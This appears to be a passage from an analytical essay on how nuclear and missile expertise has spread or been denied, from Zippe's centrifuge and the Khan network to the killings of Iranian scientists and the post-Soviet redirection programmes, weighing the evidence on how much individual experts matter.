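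Drawing on Kemp's research, Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Zippe's Centrifuges* that three changes fixed most of the problems Beams had been unable to solve. The rotor spun on the tip of a needle, so there was almost no friction. Loose bearings let it settle around its own centre of mass instead of shaking. Electromagnetic fields turned it, as in an electric motor. None of this needed special materials, and most of the engineering dated from around 1900, so Beams could have used this design during the war if he had thought of it.

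The Soviet Union moved Zippe to a transit camp in Kiev for two years, then released him in 1956. He could take no notes or reports, but he says, "I had it in my head", in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a repost of a New York Times article. At a conference in Amsterdam in 1957, he was astonished at how far Western researchers were behind his old group. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, hired him in 1958 to rebuild the machine at Beams's university. An AEC paper from April 1960, which the National Security Archive (2022) published, confirms that he and his colleagues there had duplicated the Soviet work. American officials asked him to become a citizen and join their secret programme, but he refused and went to work for a company in Frankfurt.

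Steenbeck had supplied the theory for Zippe's centrifuge, and a Soviet engineer named Sinjov later accused Zippe of taking credit for Soviet work. Sinjov said the German design, which was three metres long when it reached his factory in Leningrad, was impractical until his team refined it. But Zippe said he had worked on short centrifuges in Leningrad for two years. According to Sinjov, the Soviet Union did not challenge Zippe's Western patent because doing so would have revealed that it had centrifuges. Whoever deserved the credit, Zippe had learned enough from the group to rebuild its machine without its files or workshop.

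Others could soon work on the centrifuge without Zippe. His progress reports from Virginia, which were unclassified and included diagrams and photographs, put much of what he knew on paper. The AEC then paid Union Carbide to develop the design further. Within 15 months, a team of at most 15 people had learned to make every component and had linked the machines together, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

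### Britain after the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also called the McMahon Act, shut British scientists out of American work on nuclear weapons. It barred Americans from giving other countries information about bomb design or the production of fissile material, and made no exception for Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to share work on the bomb, and in 1944 to continue after the war, but few members of Congress knew this when they passed the Act. The arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, had hardened opinion in Congress that spring.

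After the Act, British scientists could still use what they had learned at Los Alamos. William Penney, who had studied the effects of explosions there, led the design of a British bomb. His team started from a working manual that the Los Alamos veterans had reconstructed from memory. Fuchs, who had returned to run theoretical physics at the atomic research laboratory at Harwell, also advised the British programme, and for a time he did so while passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

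Exclusion hurt Britain more in producing plutonium, because the Americans had kept British scientists away from the Hanford reactors during the war. Britain had to develop its own production reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, and the first did not start until October 1950. Physics Today's review of *Churchill's Bomb* describes a "lonely road" that ended when Britain tested its bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

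In his book, Graham Farmelo asks why Britain ended up as the junior partner when its own programme had started months before the Manhattan Project.

It is hard to say how long the Act delayed Britain. The government did not formally decide to build a bomb until January 1947, and the work then took five years, partly because the government was slow to release staff. In 1949 the two countries discussed sharing information again, but Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended any real chance of an agreement.

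Cooperation resumed in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress amended the Act to allow the United States to share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain therefore regained access after showing that it could develop weapons without American help. It still benefited from the access, and soon adopted an American design for its hydrogen bombs.

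### Qian Xuesen and China's returning scientists

Qian Xuesen moved from China to the United States as a student in 1935. He became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers, including von Braun.

In 1950 the government withdrew Qian's security clearance because it believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes the allegations against him as unproven. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. They then kept him in the Los Angeles area for five years, apparently so that his technical knowledge would go out of date. He sailed for China in September 1955, after talks in which the United States sought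 the release of Americans held there. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the Navy, later called the treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the country had ever done. Critics of the China Initiative, a later American campaign against Chinese espionage, have often cited the case.

Articles about Qian often state that he worked on the Manhattan Project, but there seems to be no good evidence for this. His known wartime work was on rockets and jet propulsion. He wrote about nuclear-powered rockets after the war, which may have encouraged the claim.

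Qian became the first head of the missile research academy that China's defence ministry set up in 1956. He taught its recruits, many of whom had never seen a missile, and helped persuade the leadership that missiles deserved priority. The Soviet Union helped by supplying R-2 missiles, drawings and engineers under a 1957 agreement. The first missile that China built and launched, in November 1960, was a copy of the R-2, which was developed from the German V-2. China's first missile of its own design failed in 1962, and an improved version flew in 1964.

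Qian Xuesen had even less to do with the atomic bomb, which China tested in October 1964. Qian Sanqiang, an unrelated physicist who trained in Paris and returned in 1948, organised much of the early nuclear research. Peng Huanwu returned from Britain in 1947, and Deng Jiaxian, who led the bomb's theoretical design, returned from the United States in 1950 with a new doctorate. All three fit the pattern Carrigan found, in which scientists trained abroad and then returned. Yu Min, who was central to the hydrogen bomb of 1967, trained entirely in China.

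The Soviet Union also helped with the bomb. It provided equipment for the Lanzhou enrichment plant, which made the uranium for the first test, and promised a sample bomb. It withdrew the promise in 1959 and its advisers in 1960, so Chinese scientists had to finish the work themselves. Without Qian, China would probably still have had its bomb in 1964 and its copy of the R-2 in about 1960. He may have made more difference afterwards, since an experienced leader was hard to replace once the Soviet advisers had gone. Still, the claim that the United States gave China its missiles and bomb by expelling him is a large exaggeration.

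### When denial delays a rival

Denial works best against countries that have little industry or expertise of their own. In 1964 Union Carbide estimated how long various countries would need to build a centrifuge plant, with and without knowledge of American work. The National Security Archive gives the results.

| Type of country | Without knowledge of American work | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | 8 years | 5 years |
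| Intermediate | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

By these estimates, secrecy would delay an industrial country by three years but could stop a non-industrial one. The figures are only a contractor's judgement, and Union Carbide had estimated shorter times four years earlier. If Kemp is right that nearly any state can now build basic centrifuges, the last row of the table is out of date.

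Denial also fails if the rival has another source. According to Burr (2015), the United States stopped a German company from selling centrifuges to Brazil in 1954, but Brazil bought them a few years later, once West Germany could decide for itself. In 1960 American officials persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to make their centrifuge research secret. John McCone, the head of the AEC, doubted that this would work but thought it was "worth trying". The secrecy held for about 15 years, until A. Q. Khan stole the Dutch plans. The United States and Britain had also tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore made an enriched uranium bomb slow and expensive to build, but it could use the stolen design to build a plutonium bomb instead.

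A country can also deny a scientist's knowledge to a rival by keeping him until that knowledge is out of date, but this works only if the rival has kept up with the field in the meantime. The United States tried it with Qian and the Soviet Union with Zippe, and neither attempt worked well. What Qian knew about rockets in 1950 was still far beyond what China had in 1955, and Zippe's centrifuge was still better than anything in the West after his two years in Kiev.

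## Hiring, luring away and killing nuclear experts

The centrifuge that Zippe brought west reached Pakistan through A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe. In 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, he got access to secret centrifuge designs in 1974 and left for Pakistan in 1975. The Dutch government spent the next five years investigating what he had taken. Although Khan stole the technology, he otherwise fits Carrigan's pattern of scientists who train abroad and return.

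Pakistan's bomb depended a good deal on people other than Khan. His enrichment project there relied on foreign suppliers. He told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that he had bought his equipment mainly through front companies, including some in Japan and Singapore, which charged commissions of 15 to 25 percent. The interview is cited on exportcontrols.info, a website of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that China supplied enriched uranium and a bomb design in the 1980s, and that Chinese technicians stayed at a Pakistani enrichment plant until it was fully working.

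Khan then became a supplier. Iran bought centrifuge technology from his network in 1987, and Libya and North Korea later did too. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) gives his motives as money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology. It suggests that the technical articles he published in the late 1980s also served as advertisements.

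Experts still disagree about how far Khan acted on his own. Kroenig has argued that senior Pakistani officials backed him because they wanted to make trouble for the United States, according to an event summary by Robert Litwak of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, said that the centrifuge sales to North Korea had some support from above, while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event report. If Kroenig is right, stricter rules for individual scientists would not have stopped the sales, because the government would have been taking part in them.

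### The Germans who helped Iraq

Iraq hired foreigners for its centrifuge programme, which began in 1987 with an old American design and was soon in trouble. That year Iraq also secretly bought half of H+H Metalform, a small German machine maker, which brought in a retired engineer, Walter Busse, in 1988. According to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, Busse had made centrifuges for Urenco at the German company MAN, after Zippe recruited him in the 1960s. Busse recommended Bruno Stemmler, a former colleague who thought MAN had underpaid and undervalued him.

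In August 1988 the two men flew to Baghdad with Dietrich Hinze, a co-owner of H+H. Stemmler carried a blue bag containing a stack of centrifuge documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick. Hinze saw the documents and changed his seat. Over dinner he asked Stemmler whether this wasn't dangerous, and Stemmler replied that he could do what he wanted with his own know-how.

Iraqi scientists often questioned Stemmler alone, because he might have said less in front of colleagues. They took him to their secret laboratory by such a roundabout route that he later placed it in the wrong part of Baghdad. He had forgotten much and was sometimes wrong, but they said that even his mistakes helped them analyse their problems. They valued his documents most. They said that his designs "might have looked strange" if they had not already struggled with the American machine. Although the documents were explicit knowledge,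 the Iraqis needed some experience of their own before they could use them.

Stemmler earned at least 150,000 marks. He also hoped for a professorship in Baghdad, with a house on the Tigris, a butler, a chauffeur and a woman. The Iraqis objected only to the last request. Neither he nor the other Germans seem to have set out to help build a bomb. Iraq's buyers liked to start with legal, well-paid orders and move on to doubtful ones once a supplier depended on the money. A lawyer who defended two of the Germans said it was hard to get out once the work had started. The Germans told themselves that the centrifuges were for civil fuel, or that Iraq would never get them to work.

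German law did little to deter them. When Stemmler asked a colleague at MAN for more documents and said that Iraq or Iran wanted them, the colleague refused but suggested that they forget the conversation. Busse and Stemmler died before 1995, when Iraq disclosed the full extent of their help. Karl Heinz Schaab, a third specialist, sold Iraq classified documents and fled to Brazil, then came back and pleaded guilty to treason. The court sentenced him to five years but counted his 15 months in a Brazilian jail three times, so he was released but owed 80,000 marks in fines and fees, according to exportcontrols.info. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who worked with Khan's network, got five and a half years in a plea bargain, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*.

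### The allegation about Danilenko

In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, reported that an outside expert had given Iran important technical help. Other sources identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute for three decades until 1989. According to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, Danilenko denies helping Iran's nuclear programme and says his work at the institute was unrelated to nuclear weapons.

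The innocent explanation for Danilenko's time in Iran is that he specialised in making synthetic diamonds, which have civilian uses. The public evidence does not establish whether the allegation is true. Even if it is, he was one adviser to a programme that already had many scientists of its own.

### How much a programme depends on foreign experts

From Iraq's case, exportcontrols.info concludes that a state is unlikely to get nuclear weapons without the help of many foreigners who ask no questions. According to the site, the German specialists had put Iraq on course to make enough uranium for several bombs a year by the mid-1990s, if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. But when the Gulf War bombing began in January 1991, Iraq's centrifuges had produced no significant amount of enriched uranium. Inspectors believed the team was close to being able to build and run a single centrifuge with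 confidence. Carrigan notes that Iraqi scientists had also used a report Zippe published in 1960, so they might have reached a similar design without Stemmler, though probably later.

Kroenig's statistics give some support to the view that outside help is decisive. States that received sensitive nuclear assistance, such as a bomb design or an enrichment plant, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Of the nine states that had acquired them by 2000, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help. France built Israel a reactor, trained Israeli scientists in its laboratories and let Israelis observe its bomb tests. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for similar help in the 1960s, got none and never built a bomb.

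However, Kroenig counts equipment, designs and training together, so his result cannot show how much the people mattered. Suppliers may also have preferred partners that were likely to succeed anyway. Libya is the clearest case of help that failed. It bought everything in Khan's catalogue, but after it gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the merchandise still in packing crates.

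Kemp disagrees with exportcontrols.info and thinks nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge alone. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". His evidence included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks running a research programme is still hard, and that this defeated Libya and possibly Iraq. Most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, chose not to build weapons. Kemp would therefore prefer governments to work on the reasons states want the bomb.

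The political scientist Jacques Hymans puts even more weight on management. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counts seven countries that started a dedicated weapons project before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten countries that started one after 1970, only three had succeeded by 2012, in about 17 years on average. Hymans mainly blames leaders who bullied their scientists instead of trusting their professional judgement.

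Iraq is Hymans's best example. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first working machine would take. He thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, so he said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, an expensive rotor cracked on its first test. Kamel also made scientists compete with each other and repeat work that others had finished. Hymans thinks that Iraq had enough equipment by 1991 to build a bomb within a couple of years, but that its staff were too exhausted and divided to do it. If so, the Germans were advising an organisation that could not make good use of their advice.

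Hymans has only 17 cases, and other things changed after 1970, including controls on nuclear exports. He replies that governments enforced those controls seriously only from the 1990s, about 20 years after the slowdown began. North Korea is harder for him to explain, because although in 2012 he could point to its failed test of 2006 and its poor one of 2009 as signs of bad management, in 2017 it tested a far more powerful weapon. Harsh management may therefore delay a bomb more often than it prevents one.

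Carrigan found that weapons states rarely hired foreigners, which is further evidence that such experts are seldom decisive. South Africa, which built several bombs before dismantling them, already had physicists with a good grasp of theory in the 1950s and sent some of them abroad for practical experience. Carrigan reports that five of its laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Iran has also sent people abroad to train. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while the United States was watching for Russian experts who might leave. Of eleven senior Iranian scientists whom Israel named after killing them in 2025, at least three had Russian doctorates and most of the others had Iranian ones.

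A hired expert can probably save a well-run programme some time, but seems to do little for a badly run one. Programmes that have to import most of their senior staff depend most on hired experts, and have also been the easiest to disrupt.

### Egypt's German rocket engineers

Egypt's rocket programme of the early 1960s depended on hired German engineers, some of whom had worked on Nazi Germany's rockets. In July 1962 Egypt test-fired its first rockets, and President Nasser boasted they could reach any target south of Beirut. Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, then began a campaign against the engineers. In September Heinz Krug, who ran a company supplying the project, disappeared in Munich. In November a parcel bomb badly injured the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, one of the chief engineers, and another killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. The following February a gunman in Germany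 shot at a guidance specialist and missed.

The campaign soon became an embarrassment. In March 1963 Swiss authorities arrested two agents for threatening the daughter of another engineer. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion did not want to endanger Israel's relations with West Germany, and the head of the Mossad resigned. West Germany later helped draw the engineers home with offers of work. Most had left Egypt by the mid-1960s, and the rockets never had a reliable guidance system.

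The Egyptian case is probably the best example of a programme that suffered from losing its experts, but it is hard to say how much the violence contributed. The engineers had reason to be afraid, but they also had somewhere better to go. Egypt was also short of money and had few people of its own who could replace them.

Israel is suspected of using similar methods against Iraq's suppliers. In 1980 the Mossad allegedly bombed the home of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, and his company's offices, as a warning to Europeans who worked on Iraq's nuclear project. German suppliers later said they had worried about Israeli retaliation in the 1980s, but they kept supplying Iraq.

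### Encouraging Iranians to defect

The Los Angeles Times reported in December 2007 that the CIA had begun a secret programme in 2005, known as "the Brain Drain", to persuade Iranian nuclear scientists and officials to defect. The aim was to weaken Iran's nuclear programme as well as to learn about it. According to the newspaper's sources, fewer than six well-placed Iranians had left, and none could give a full picture of the nuclear work. The journalist Daniel Golden reported in his book *Spy Schools* (2017) that the CIA had staged academic conferences abroad so that its officers could approach Iranian scientists there.

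The case of Shahram Amiri, an Iranian scientist, shows how badly a defection can turn out. He disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and reappeared in the United States. American officials said he had come willingly and given them useful information, but he said the CIA had kidnapped him. He returned to Iran in 2010, apparently because he missed his family, and Iran hanged him as a spy in 2016.

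A defector takes skills away from a programme without anyone dying, and can also explain what the programme is doing. But a state can make defection very hard by watching its scientists and keeping their families in the country. The reported number of defectors is far too small to have emptied a programme with thousands of staff. Defections may have had more effect by making governments suspicious, since a government that fears them may stop its scientists from travelling, but there is no good public measure of this.

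### The killings of Iranian scientists

Plans to kill nuclear scientists date back to the Second World War. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) recounts that in December 1944 the American agent Moe Berg took a pistol to a lecture Heisenberg gave in Zurich, with orders to shoot him if he gave any sign that Germany was close to a bomb. Heisenberg gave no such sign, and Berg did not shoot. The German Army had given up on a bomb about three years earlier, so there was hardly a programme for the killing to stop.

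The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep a rival from getting weapons of mass destruction. The United States and Israel are the alleged attackers in most of these cases. Jordan and Whitlark describe the data in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*.

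In Iran, bombs and gunmen killed four scientists between January 2010 and January 2012. On the day one of them, Majid Shahriari, was killed, his colleague Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom many regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear weapons work. Israel did not claim these attacks. Counts of the scientists killed differ, partly because some earlier deaths are disputed. Jordan and Whitlark count ten between 2007 and early June 2025, while the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six.

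Israel acted openly in June 2025, when it attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military at the start of a twelve-day war. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, Israel killed nine of Iran's ten most senior nuclear scientists in their homes at the same moment, and the tenth a few hours later. Abbasi-Davani was among the dead. The Israeli military published eleven names, and press reports put the total at 14 or more. The institute identified 19, but found no evidence that the eight people missing from the Israeli list had belonged to Iran's weapons organisations. One was a scientist's wife, and another was an AI expert who may have died from an explosion next door.

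The killings continued in 2026, when American and Israeli forces again attacked Iran. According to the Michigan radio station WHMI, the dead included Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, the defence research organisation that Israel and the United States link to nuclear weapons work. Iranian media have also blamed Israel for deaths that may have had other causes. In June 2026 the Iranian AI researcher Ali Ehsanian died in Nice, and Iran's state broadcaster Press TV accused the Mossad. Ben Ari (2026) noted in *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* that nobody had yet made the circumstances public.

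### How much delay the killings caused

The earlier killings seem to have had little lasting effect. The institute thinks the 2025 attacks did serious damage, but it calls the ones before them manageable and disruptive in the short term. In Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, Lova Rinel, an analyst in Paris, said of Fakhrizadeh's death: "It delayed the program but they still have a program. So it doesn't work." By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. But most of the dead specialized in weapons, not enrichment, and the delay to weapons work is much harder to see from outside.

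Israeli officials make far larger claims about the killings of June 2025. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said that the loss of the whole group of scientists had made it "virtually impossible" for Iran to build a weapon with its remaining materials and equipment, according to Khabarhub's *Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists, says report*. He had an obvious interest in presenting the operation as a success.

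The Institute for Science and International Security gives better reasons for expecting a long delay. The eleven scientists on the Israeli list were 60 years old on average, and at least six had been senior managers at SPND. In such a secret programme, perhaps only a few people knew how all the parts fitted together. Israel also destroyed laboratories, equipment and a copy of the programme's archive, so successors would have fewer documents to learn from. If Sims is right that skill depends on files, instruments and colleagues as well as individuals, attacking all of these at once should do more damage than killing one scientist at a time.

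Iran, however, had been preparing for such losses for more than twenty years. In 2003, when it scaled down its weapons programme and hid what was left, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi told colleagues to document all their work so far, and Masoud Alimohammadi urged them not to lose good staff. Alimohammadi died in the first bombing of 2010 and Tehranchi in June 2025. Ten of the eleven on the Israeli list had also held university posts, so they had probably trained many possible successors. One Iranian official said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, but the president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, said that filling the gap would take time.

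Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, said in a Fox News report carried by WWBL that the full impact of the campaign "remains unclear". He expects Iran to find new managers and scientists but to have trouble replacing the experience of those killed. This seems the most reasonable view. The attacks on people also coincided with attacks on buildings, so even a good estimate of the total delay would not show how much of it the killings caused.

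### Fear and anger among the survivors

Killing a scientist may also frighten others away from the work. During the 2025 war Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of Iranian scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informants. Zarka said people Iran asks to join a future weapons programme "will think twice about it". Lamson also thinks fear could make them less willing to take part.

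Hymans predicted the opposite in 2012, calling assassinations "a loser's bet" because they can unite scientists behind a government that they would otherwise resent. His evidence was Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor in 1981. Before the attack, Saddam Hussein had put his best nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest. Afterwards he released Jafar to lead a dedicated weapons project, and for some years its scientists worked with determination. The comparison is imperfect because a raid on a reactor threatens scientists' lives much less than a campaign of assassination does.

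The car bomb did not deter Abbasi-Davani. He became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation the following year, and shortly before his death he said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. But he was a committed member of the Revolutionary Guard, and a young physicist with other job offers might well choose differently.

Iran's government has used the deaths to build support. Press TV's *How Martyr Majid Shahriari’s scientific feats advanced Iran’s nuclear and technological capabilities* (2026) celebrated Shahriari sixteen years after his death, and Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) honoured the scientists killed in both wars. These tributes show how the government wants Iranians to feel, but its scientists may feel differently. The political reaction in 2020 is better evidence of a backlash. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's killing, Iran's parliament passed a law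 that required more enrichment and threatened to restrict inspections.

### Legal and moral objections

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross generally treats civilian weapons scientists as protected, but notes that some experts had doubts about extreme cases, such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. Defenders of the June 2025 killings argue that the scientists were legitimate targets because they were helping a hostile government develop a weapon it could use against Israel. This argument is weaker for the killings of 2010–2012 and 2020, when Israel and Iran were not openly at war.

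The moral case for the killings is that a few deaths might prevent a nuclear attack. Like the case for shooting Heisenberg, it depends on the bomb being a real and fairly near prospect. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress they did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Israel said its own intelligence showed recent progress towards one. If Iran had not decided to build a bomb, the killings may have prevented very little and may have given its leaders a new reason to want one.

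The 2025 attacks also killed many people who were not scientists. Global Village Space's *Iranian nuclear scientist and his family killed in Israeli attack* cites a report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim that Mostafa Sadati-Armaki died with his wife, their three children and his in-laws. Hours before the ceasefire, Israel killed Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber in northern Iran. A local official cited by Haaretz (2025) said nine people died in that strike, while Ynetnews' *‘Iran’s atomic bomb hope’* reported that 15 other people had died, including relatives. A missile aimed at a scientist's home is especially likely to kill a family, although defenders of such strikes can reply that bombing nuclear plants kills bystanders too.

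Other states could also copy the practice. Many physicists' work has both civilian and military uses, so a government could describe almost any of them as a weapons scientist. Rehman warns that AI developers could come to be seen as targets too.

Attacks on a nuclear state could also spread its expertise. Some analysts fear that Iran's surviving scientists could sell what they know if the government loses control. But Kelsey Davenport, an arms control expert, told WHMI that the risk of nuclear material reaching the black market remained low for now.

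## Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay at home

The collapse of the Soviet Union at the end of 1991 left tens of thousands of weapons scientists poor and short of work. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, and senior scientists were soon earning less than $50 a month. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea, so they set up redirection programmes, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research.

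Estimates of how many scientists posed a risk varied widely. In the early 1990s, officials in Washington commonly put the number at about 500. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000), an American who ran the first redirection programme, thought it should be about 60,000, with half of them in aerospace, a third in the nuclear complex and the rest in chemical and biological weapons. The low estimate counted people who could lead a weapons programme, but Schweitzer argued that most countries of concern already had leaders and wanted specialists and engineers who could solve particular problems. Iraq's experience supports his argument, since the Germans it hired knew about centrifuges rather than bombs.

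Some people were certainly trying to hire these scientists. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet from a Hong Kong company that claimed to have files on hundreds of Soviet rocket, missile and nuclear weapons experts who would work abroad for reasonable pay. Six years later he still did not know whether anyone had taken up the offer.

### How the programmes worked

On 17 February 1992 the American secretary of state, James Baker, and President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the agreement that November. Russia's parliament never ratified it, so the centre operated in Moscow on a "temporary" basis throughout its time there. It funded its first projects in 1994. A sister organisation in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, followed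 in 1995.

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the agency that audits the US government for Congress, describes how scientists applied for funding. A team sent a proposal through its institute to its own government, which had to approve it and certify the team's weapons experience. The centre then passed the proposal to the donors, who chose what to fund. American officials assessed each proposal's scientific merit and possible military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. Before one meeting in 2001, they reviewed 148 proposals, of which 92 met their criteria, but they had money for only 31.

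The centres paid scientists through their personal bank accounts, so institute directors could not keep the money. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. In return, the scientists worked on such things as cancer drugs, reactor safety and environmental cleanup.

The US Department of Energy ran two further programmes. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention brought weapons institutes together with American companies, in the hope that joint projects would lead to lasting private jobs. The Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to create civilian jobs in the closed cities where Russia designed and built its nuclear weapons, and to help Russia shrink its weapons complex. The initiative ended in September 2006, when its agreement with Russia expired, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). The figures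 below are from GAO's two reports.

| Programme | Began | Paid scientists directly | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC, Moscow | 1994 | Yes | $283 million for projects by March 2001 |
| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine | 1995 | Yes | $45 million for projects by March 2001 |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | 1994 | Yes | About $309 million by 2007 |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative | 1998 | No | About $16 million committed by December 2000 |

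The ISTC kept growing for some years. Schweitzer (2012), in *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center*, reports that more than 30,000 former weapons scientists took part in its work and that donors contributed more than $1 billion. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* puts the number of people funded at about 76,000, which presumably includes many who had never worked on weapons.

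The United States also brought some of the scientists to America. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of October 1992 let up to 750 scientists and engineers with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology settle in the country without a job offer, and Congress later raised the limit to 950. Like the schemes that now attract AI researchers, it offered a permanent move. A physicist who settled in California was no longer likely to work for Iran and needed no more grants from the ISTC. But the Act added to the brain drain from Russia that the ISTC was meant to reduce, and even 950 places were far too few for a problem that might involve 60,000 people.

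### Who said they would go

The best survey of people inside the weapons complex is *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001). The Carnegie Endowment commissioned the Russian sociologist Valentin Tikhonov to study five closed nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. He found that over 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month, and that 58 percent of experts had to take second jobs. Fourteen percent of the experts wanted to work outside Russia, and 6 percent were interested in moving "any place at all". One respondent did not see why the employer mattered, because "I will be working, not robbing or killing".

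The missile experts were in some ways more worrying. Only 28 percent needed second jobs, but 25 percent wanted to emigrate and 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex. Low pay was therefore not the only reason people were willing to leave.

Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber asked more directly about countries of concern. Between November 2002 and January 2003 they surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. About 20 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. According to the Wilson Center, the share was 12 percent among those who had received Western grants and 25 percent among the rest. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

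However, the survey measured only what people said. Scientists could tell an interviewer they would consider a job in Iran without committing to anything, but taking one would mean leaving home, probably breaking Russian secrecy laws and perhaps never working in the West. On the other hand, anyone seriously thinking of selling secrets had good reason to say no.

The difference between the two groups is also weak evidence that grants changed anyone's mind. Donors probably favoured productive scientists with contacts abroad, who had better alternatives to North Korea even without a grant. It would be fairer to compare grant recipients with the 12 percent of respondents who had applied for Western grants and been turned down, but the Wilson Center's figures combine them with the 38 percent who had never applied. Scientists with only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western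 ones. Contact with Western colleagues could have made scientists less willing to go, but Russian grants were also small and may have gone to different kinds of scientists.

Many of the respondents had never worked on weapons. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, and *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball 2008) explains that the sample excluded the entire military-industrial complex. The abstract of *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) nevertheless calls the respondents "WMD scientists" (specialists in weapons of mass destruction). The respondents who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others. This is mildly reassuring about the sample, but it doesn't replace a survey of the closed cities.

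Ball and Gerber also had ties to the programmes they were judging. The State Department funded the survey from its ISTC programme, and Ball worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which ran some of the Energy Department's projects. None of this makes the answers false, but the survey is better evidence that a minority was open to offers than that grants made that minority smaller.

### How many are known to have gone

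The mass exodus of weapons specialists that newspapers predicted in 1992 did not happen. Schweitzer knew of few documented cases in which nuclear specialists had broken Russia's secrecy rules. In late 1992 Russian security officers stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were leaving for North Korea. In 1998 two American journalists found that Iranian officials had been visiting former biological weapons institutes around Moscow and offering salaries of $5,000 a month. Two scientists told the journalists that about half a dozen colleagues had travelled to Iran. The best-known later case, Danilenko's, remains an allegation.

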